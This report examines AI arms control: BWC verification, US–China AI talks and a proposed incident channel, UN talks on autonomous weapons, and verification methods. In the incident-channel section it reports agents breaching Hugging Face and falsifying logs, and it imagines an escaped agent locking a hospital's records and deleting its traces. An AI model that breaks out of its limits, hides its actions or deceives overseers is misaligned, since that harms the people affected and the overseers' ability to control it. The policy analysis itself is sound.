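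As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology rather than what they possess. The 1925 protocol did this for germ weapons, and an attack is easier to notice than a laboratory. But as they admit, other states can then respond only after the damage is done. That delay might be tolerable for cyberattacks on hospitals, but a response would be of little use against a state that had already gained a decisive advantage.

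### What the ban achieved

Biological weapons spread less widely than many people feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, gives the convention much of the credit. No government today openly claims a right to these weapons. Even the Soviet Union had to hide its programme behind medical research and lie about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The ban also gave Yeltsin a commitment to return to.

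It is harder to say how much restraint the convention caused. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, so many armies had little use for them anyway. The ban also hasn't stopped every state. The US State Department said in 2024 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, which both deny. An unverified ban seems to work best on states that were only mildly tempted. AI is a poor candidate for such a ban because governments expect it to be extremely useful.

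### Verification by AI

In a speech to the UN on 23 September 2025, Donald Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years. Fluegel (2025) reported in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the verification problem but urged diplomats to use the political opening before it closed.

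Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, reports that Washington submitted no working paper. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed more modest uses for AI, such as helping governments fill in annual reports, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (March 2026) found that nobody had yet used AI tools even for the annual reports.

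Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, AI could still help if it let governments detect more from scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, because they would then need less from inspectors. But it would still have to infer what a laboratory was for, and a cheating state could feed it misleading data. DiEuliis warns in *Artificial Intelligence* that states could manipulate such systems to hide activity. Russia would also have as much reason to distrust a system built in America as Iraq had to distrust inspectors who included CIA agents.

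The convention's members have been negotiating a package of reforms since 2023. They agree on most of it, including nearly all the text on what future talks about verification should cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every member has to consent, Iran and Russia have raised objections, and in August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. The last five days of negotiations begin on 7 December 2026. The Italian diplomat who chaired the conference that launched the negotiations has warned that the process could collapse if they fail. Even if they succeed, inspectors would still be years away, because the draft provides for further talks about verification.

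## US–China talks on AI since 2023

The United States and China have no AI treaty comparable to the Biological Weapons Convention, which imposes a ban even though nobody can check compliance. Since 2023 they have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans involved in certain military decisions. These are confidence-building measures of the simplest kind, closer to the 1963 hotline than to the 1986 rules that let Western inspectors observe Soviet military exercises.

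### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They also restored contacts between their armed forces, several of which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese diplomats complained about American restrictions on their country's technology companies. Each government published its own summary of the talks. No second round followed under Biden.

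In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government could verify the other's compliance without seeing its launch procedures, and neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision, so they gave up little by making the promise. But China's agreement was new. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to join them.

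### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A month earlier, the American company Anthropic had released Mythos, a model whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed officials in both countries. After the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The summit's main slogan was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it.

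The first round took place in New York on 20 September, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escape their makers' control.

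Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. The two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese government added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

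The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China kept the word "AI" in its own text and said it respected the American wording. The different terms are harmless in a press release, but officials writing a rule about which incidents to report would have to settle whether the rule covers every chatbot or only the most capable systems.

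The next round was due in November, and the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported that the two sides had agreed on the 27th. Apparently, neither government had announced by 5 December that the meeting had taken place. There were also no reports that the military memorandum had been signed. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (3 December 2026) described slow progress on it.

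| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Where they put it in writing | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold AI talks and renew military contacts | Both governments' summaries | One round of AI talks, in Geneva |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries | No published procedures |
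| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a new government dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry confirmed it | A first round in New York |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' lists of results | A second round planned, with no public outcome |
| Washington, September 2026 | A military memorandum on crises | China's list | No reported signature |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Nowhere, in that form | No published definition |

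None of these agreements came with a way to check it.

The military talks have at least become regular. A working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reports that the two sides have not published who could activate such a channel or what either would have to do. Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post's sources, reported that Beijing was keen on the memorandum, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover.

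China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This has put AI on the agenda of two very senior officials who meet often, which the Geneva talks never did. It also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027, and puts officials who work mainly on tariffs in charge of it. If the truce collapses, the incident channel could easily end too.

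### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and joined Vladimir Putin in a statement on nuclear war the same day. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit for military AI, under which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

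VOA, the American government broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. China's account is much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could refer to almost any use of the technology. The Lima promise was narrower than Bessent's, but both governments put it in writing.

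Even in Bessent's version, it is unclear what the promise would rule out. A general might approve an operation against an enemy's air defences at dawn, with software then choosing 400 targets during the day. A human would have been involved in launching the operation, but no human would have chosen a target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. UN diplomats have argued for years over much the same question about autonomous weapons.

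Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that China's army wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its enemies. A rule that a human must approve each decision would reduce that speed, so both armies would be giving up more than they did with the Lima promise. The rule would also be very hard to verify, because the evidence would be in command software and logs that neither army would show the other. The two governments could still tell each other which officers must approve which kinds of attack. An outsider could not confirm these descriptions, but officers who had given them would find it somewhat harder to abandon the rule quietly.

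### Rivalry in the same months

The United States did not slow down during these talks. As Xi's visit ended in September, Trump said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." At the summit in Shenzhen, he said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

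On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few.

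On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told an audience in Washington that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation" of China. The same day, China's commerce ministry listed American measures it objected to, including the rule on rented computing power, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and planned limits on American investment (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

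Bessent sees no conflict between competing and keeping humans in charge of weapons, and on that narrow point he is right. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline while they were building thousands of warheads. But the chip controls affect how Beijing sees American intentions. If Beijing thinks Washington is trying to hold it back permanently, it has less reason to assume that a strange event in its hospitals or power grid was an accident.

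### How an incident channel would work

AI agents have already breached outside systems, though not yet in an incident between the United States and China. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the breach. Australia said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar breach was not a deliberate attack.

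The White House has not explained which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Each government needs to hear about serious AI incidents before it can warn the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make large AI companies report them. The deadline for reporting matters, because a report that reaches Washington after three days is of little use to a hospital in China.

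A duty to report AI incidents would need a threshold, because ordinary hacking between the two countries happens every day and reporting all of it would bury the important messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything that involves nuclear command. The rule must also specify which government has to report an incident. If a Chinese company runs an American model on rented chips in Malaysia, each of the three governments could assume that another will report it.

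Each side needs technical staff on duty at all hours who can interpret network logs and have the authority to send a first message without waiting for a minister's approval.

AI can now imitate an official's voice well enough to fool a colleague, so the channel should carry coded text over a dedicated line. Frequent test messages would show that the line works and that somebody is reading the messages.

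In using the channel, the country that suffers the incident could reveal which software its hospitals use and how it detects intruders, and the country where the agent came from could reveal a weakness in its best model. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects such information. The first message should therefore contain only what the other side needs to stop the damage.

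Beijing seems to have thought about several of these points. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account close to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what information to share. It also called for consequences for a side that fails to report. That demand goes further than anything American officials have publicly mentioned.

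### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network, and the agent escapes. At 1 a.m. in Chengdu, China, it gets into a hospital's computers, locks the patient records and deletes its traces. The hospital turns ambulances away. By 3 a.m. Chinese investigators have followed the traffic to a data centre in Virginia, but they cannot tell whether a company or the US military is responsible.

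With a good channel, the night might continue like this:

1. The company's engineers notice the agent's traffic, start shutting it down, and call an American government office, as the law requires them to do within an hour.
2. The duty officer sees that patients abroad are at risk, which meets the threshold.
3. The officer sends Beijing the time of the escape, the network addresses the agent is using, and a statement that no government agency directed it. The message also says that the company will have stopped every copy by 4 a.m. Chengdu time.
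4. The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and passes the addresses to the hospital, which blocks them.
5. At 4 a.m. Chinese technicians check whether the traffic has stopped. If it hasn't, the two teams keep working together. If the agent has reached a military network, they wake their leaders.

If the traffic stops on time, Beijing learns that the Americans can control the agent, but not that the escape was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it off. The warning is useful mainly because an attacker would be less likely to send it. Say Chinese officials start out thinking an attack and an accident are equally likely. The table uses the same reasoning as the earlier example of Soviet gestures, again with invented numbers.

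| How the channel works | Chance of a prompt warning after an accident | Chance of one after an attack | Belief in an attack after a warning | Belief in an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report quickly | 70% | 10% | 13% | 75% |
| Companies report slowly or not at all | 20% | 10% | 33% | 53% |
| Attackers often use warnings as cover | 70% | 50% | 42% | 63% |

The first row carries a risk as well as a benefit, because once a channel is reliable, silence looks like a sign of guilt. If the company hides the escape, or the agent hides it from the company, the American government won't know to report it, and Beijing may take its silence as a sign of an attack. The affected country should therefore also be able to ask questions through the channel, and the other side should have to reply within about an hour, even if only to say that it is investigating.

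### Hotlines, ships and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and American officials needed nearly half a day to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct line in June 1963. The line carried text, to avoid misunderstandings over tone and translation, and operators tested it every hour.

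The first serious use of the Washington–Moscow hotline, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, is quite close to the hospital case. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off toward it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to find out what had happened to the ship, which Soviet commanders could not tell from seeing the aircraft. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

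The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour more directly. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required crews to keep their distance, signal what they were about to do, and not practise attacks on each other. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s could explain part of the decline, but not why it lasted into the early 1980s, when relations were very poor. The agreement didn't end deliberate confrontations. Soviet ships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988.

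The American and Chinese navies have a similar arrangement. They have held maritime safety talks since 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Officers reviewed those rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to the Global Times. Experts cited by Kommersant think such mechanisms can handle a chance collision but not a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

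Chinese officials have also left American calls unanswered during crises. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing there, and Chinese officials did not take American calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The line worked, but Beijing refused the call and later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for it.

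These failures probably had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials seem to have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had decided what had happened. An AI channel could reduce that problem by giving duty officers a standard form and permission to send it. In 2023 China refused contact in order to send a message, and no technical design can prevent that. Beijing has often cut off contact between the militaries when it is angry. An AI channel could at most carry so little political meaning that nobody would gain much by closing it, which is a reason to have engineers run it.

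If the reports about the memorandum are right, the two governments have partly switched roles in 2026, with Beijing pressing for a document that Washington hesitates to sign. Washington may lose little by hesitating, because Beijing has a record of signing such documents and then not answering calls.

### What scientists have already agreed

Unofficial meetings began before the official ones and have covered more topics. From 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing brought together former officials and experts, who discussed military AI and worked on a shared list of definitions. Such definitions matter because two governments cannot write a threshold for "loss of control" until they mean the same thing by it.

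Scientists have been more ambitious. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first met in Britain in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were among the leading figures. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. An incident channel would need to cover much the same list.

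On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for more caution in developing AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several prominent Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua said that AI had already begun to improve itself. These experts share much of the American worry about losing control of AI and support cooperation on safety, but they differ on how fast to develop it.

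The Pugwash scientists played a similar role in the Cold War, and they needed Gorbachev to turn their ideas into policy. Some Chinese participants in the AI meetings advise their government, which gives them better access to people in power than most Soviet scientists had. It also makes it harder for Americans to know when these participants are speaking for themselves. Neither Trump nor Xi has adopted the AI scientists' list.

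### A beginning or a ceiling

Supporters of the talks note that they restarted only recently. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. Sisson expects no breakthrough soon but thinks a modest agreement could support later ones. Gilad Abiri, a law professor writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggests that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. This is plausible, since Bessent has said he expects the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models.

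Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but still calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. These views are compatible, since a leader who feels comfortably ahead can exchange warnings at little risk but has little reason to accept limits on that lead.

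Another obstacle is that each side treats the other's interest in safety as an admission of weakness. Trump said in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because they are behind. Two months earlier, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators had said that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

Some American arguments for talks would also worry a Chinese negotiator. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue helps the United States see China's vulnerabilities and perhaps learn how to exploit them. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports her remark as an argument for talks. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms inspections, and it could appear as soon as the two sides discuss anything more revealing than a hospital's network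 addresses.

McGuire is probably right about the next year or two, at least for limits on AI development. But an incident channel doesn't require either side to give up its lead, and the two governments have not yet finished the modest steps they promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A signed memorandum or a named office at each end of the AI channel would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

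## UN negotiations on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to write rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving the strike. The convention has 128 members, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The members gave themselves two years to finish and did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

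The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the main attempt by a large group of states to restrain military AI. Their aim is mostly to protect people in war, not to make rival states less afraid of each other. None of the rules under discussion would limit how many drones a state could build.

### A forum that needs everyone's consent

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and deals with weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Members add a protocol for each type of weapon. Existing protocols include ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Major military powers have a reason to take part because nobody can outvote them, but they can also hold the talks back.

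Members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). By December 2021 most members wanted restrictions, but that year's review conference produced only a vague statement about considering possible measures (The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*). Human Rights Watch blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly blocking treaty negotiations (*UN*, 2025).

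Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Such resolutions show what governments think but are not legally binding.

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group three years to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group held 30 days of formal meetings in that time and adopted a list of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

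### What the members agreed in November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the review conference in Geneva to start negotiating a binding protocol. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), citing Reuters. Campaigners wanted negotiators to finish within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

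Russia delayed the opening day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the members reached a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

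The mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write a text on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). The members did not agree in advance to ban any type of weapon, and they will decide the legal form by consensus only after they have a text. A government that opposes binding rules can therefore help write the text, weaken it and still refuse to be bound. But it also has less reason to obstruct the drafting, because it can take part without committing to anything.

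The mandate also leaves out much military AI, including software that recommends targets for a person to approve and AI used in cyberattacks or nuclear command.

### Bans for some weapons and limits for others

Most governments favour banning autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and regulating the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long they may operate. The main dispute is over which weapons to ban.

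The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group, defines autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This would include a drone that searches an area for tanks in general, but not a missile sent against a particular formation that officers had already picked out. On the last day of the group's talks, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what its makers intended (United Nations). This avoids the main difficulty of the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires a judgement about purpose.

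The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would allow others to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars (ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). The status of other objects can change, since a bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who drops a rifle and surrenders is protected from that moment, so a machine would have to recognize the surrender.

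The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians by being more precise. If the passengers on a targeted bus have changed, precision would help only if the weapon also detects the change. Precision would not protect a surrendering soldier, since a very accurate weapon can still kill someone who is surrendering.

Reaching consensus in September meant removing or softening much of the earlier text.

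| Subject | Earlier drafts | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Using them is prohibited | Brazil says the final text does not recognise this ban |
| Making, buying or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States refrain from it, with narrow exceptions | The chair deleted this the day before adoption |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone by July |
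| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Required | Removed, according to Brazil |
| Legal review after major changes to a weapon | Included | France lists it among the missing elements |

States disagreed over how to word the main ban. The draft of 3 September began it with "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use". Russia wanted "must not be used" and called the change purely stylistic. Norway's delegate agreed that the two meant much the same but wanted to keep the word "prohibited", because the list was supposed to become the basis of a treaty (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). The next day, Türkiye counted the paragraph among those worded with "must", which suggests that Russia's wording was adopted. Türkiye added that "must" only restated duties each country already had.

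### What counts as human control

Every government in the talks says humans should stay in control, but they mean different things by it. Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander could exercise before launch. The 2025 draft combined these ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

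Suppose a commander releases 50 drones over ten kilometres of front line, with orders to destroy artillery for the next two hours. The 2025 draft would require the commander to be able to anticipate the effects, keep the drones within a set area and switch them off in time. A campaigner would also ask whether the commander knew enough about what was in that area. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, so under its approach the decision to launch might be enough. The understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met does not settle how much control the commander would need.

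The draft of 3 September added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, because an army in an intense battle could say that supervision was not feasible.

Governments said what they wanted to happen next at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States wanted several years of detailed work on how existing law applies, with governments voluntarily sharing how they comply with it. India asked for plenty of time and warned against stigmatising the technology. China said only that it wanted a mandate everyone could accept. It has offered since 2018 to support a ban, but its definition of the banned weapons is very narrow. Among other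 criteria, they must be impossible to switch off once launched, and few armies would want a weapon like that. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and others said that more discussion without negotiation would be pointless.

### What armies already do

A UN panel reported in 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack might already have taken place, in Libya. The war in Ukraine has since given both sides a strong reason to automate, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Many drones can now finish an attack alone once the pilot has chosen the target. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a captured Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself.

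The number of people killed by drones is a poor guide to how autonomous the weapons are. KPBS reports a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but also says that humans still control such weapons, though remotely. Outsiders often cannot tell how involved a person was in a particular strike.

The gap between practice and the talks is clearest in target selection software. Peter Quaranto, a policy fellow at the University of Notre Dame, notes in an article for the university's Kroc Institute that Israel has used AI to identify and locate targets for airstrikes in Gaza. A system falls outside the Geneva mandate if an officer approves each target, even if the officer has only seconds to check it. Fully autonomous weapons seem to be less common so far, so rules agreed in 2028 could still affect how most armies adopt them. But the expert group has been meeting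 for about ten days a year, while drone makers in Ukraine update their software within weeks.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). Although Ukraine depends on drones to survive, it may see some value in limits that would also apply to Russia.

### Voluntary pledges

In February 2023 the United States proposed a non-binding alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, test them, train their operators and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 had endorsed it by late 2024, including Israel and Türkiye but not China, Russia or India. The declaration applies to all military AI, including the target selection software that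 the Geneva talks leave out. However, each government judges its own compliance. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other countries formally joined in November 2023.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

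The leading military powers have therefore not stayed involved, even though the commitments are voluntary. The summits are still useful to middle-sized countries that buy AI from others and want common standards, but they do little about the competition between the United States and China.

### A treaty without the major powers

Campaigners have proposed a more ambitious alternative, negotiating outside the CCW. After the 2021 talks failed, Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called for willing states to lead a separate process like those that banned landmines and cluster munitions (Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*).

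The landmine ban began with a similar failure. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, and 122 did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Even so, the legal trade in these mines almost stopped, treaty members destroyed more than 50 million of them, and for many years the United States hardly used any. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people takes its key phrase, "presence, proximity or contact", from the Ottawa treaty.

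The Mine Ban Treaty has lost support among countries that fear invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave it. By then Russia had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and the United States had begun supplying mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Armies could give up landmines fairly easily because they had other ways to do the same job. Autonomous drones may become much harder to replace, especially for a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Singapore argued in September that a treaty without the countries that build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum.

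An outside treaty could restrain exporters and the many armies that buy their weapons abroad, but it would probably do little to slow the competition between the major powers.

### Checking a software setting

The same drone may have one mode that requires an operator's approval to fire and another that does not. An inspector who examined it would not know which mode its crew used later. Vaynman and Volpe put drones among the technologies that states almost never manage to limit, and autonomy makes them even harder to inspect.

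In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the records of attacks instead of the weapons. Their idea works roughly like this:

1. The weapon system records what the operator saw, which target the operator chose and when the order came.
2. The army keeps the record secret, but gives an international body a short code computed from it. Any later change to the record would produce a different code.
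3. After a suspicious attack, investigators ask for the record of that attack.
4. They compute the code again. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the army filed it.

A matching code would not prove that the original record was true. An army could have software generate the operator's approval, or an operator could approve every target without looking. The method would work best for a government that wanted to follow the rules but had careless units.

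Governments are still some way from accepting even this. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in September's text should require anyone to share source code or training data. The missing clause on legal reviews would only have required each state to check its own weapons after major changes, such as a software update that changed how a drone picks targets. Russia wanted the clause deleted, and the United States said it could not accept the clause as drafted.

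Armies get some evidence by taking apart the drones they capture, as Ukraine did with the V2U, but only after someone has used the weapon.

### What rules can do without inspectors

Rules can influence what armies buy even if nobody verifies compliance. During procurement, officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon, a point emphasised at a SIPRI event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A ministry can require an off switch, a log of every attack and a limit on the area a drone may search. Manufacturers may then find it cheaper to include these features for every customer.

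Most countries will buy military AI from abroad, and *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) advises them to ask who controls remote updates. A foreign supplier with that control might be able to change how a weapon behaves after the buyer has tested it. The paper also recommends training operators to report failures and to recognise when they should not rely on a system's output.

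Rules can also settle who is to blame. Under the 2025 draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", so a commander could not excuse an unlawful strike by blaming the software. Enforcing this depends on governments investigating their own forces, which they often avoid in wartime. The rule could still make officials more reluctant to approve a weapon that nobody has tested properly.

These measures work mainly on armies that already want to obey the law, much as the unverified ban on biological weapons worked best on states that had only a weak interest in them. They offer rivals little reassurance. For example, Russian planners who knew that NATO's contracts required human approval would still have to prepare for drones that attacked without it.

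## Proposals for a verified pause in frontier AI

The rules diplomats are discussing in Geneva would leave every country free to make AI more capable. Researchers outside government have drafted stricter agreements, under which the United States and China would slow or stop frontier AI development together and check each other's compliance.

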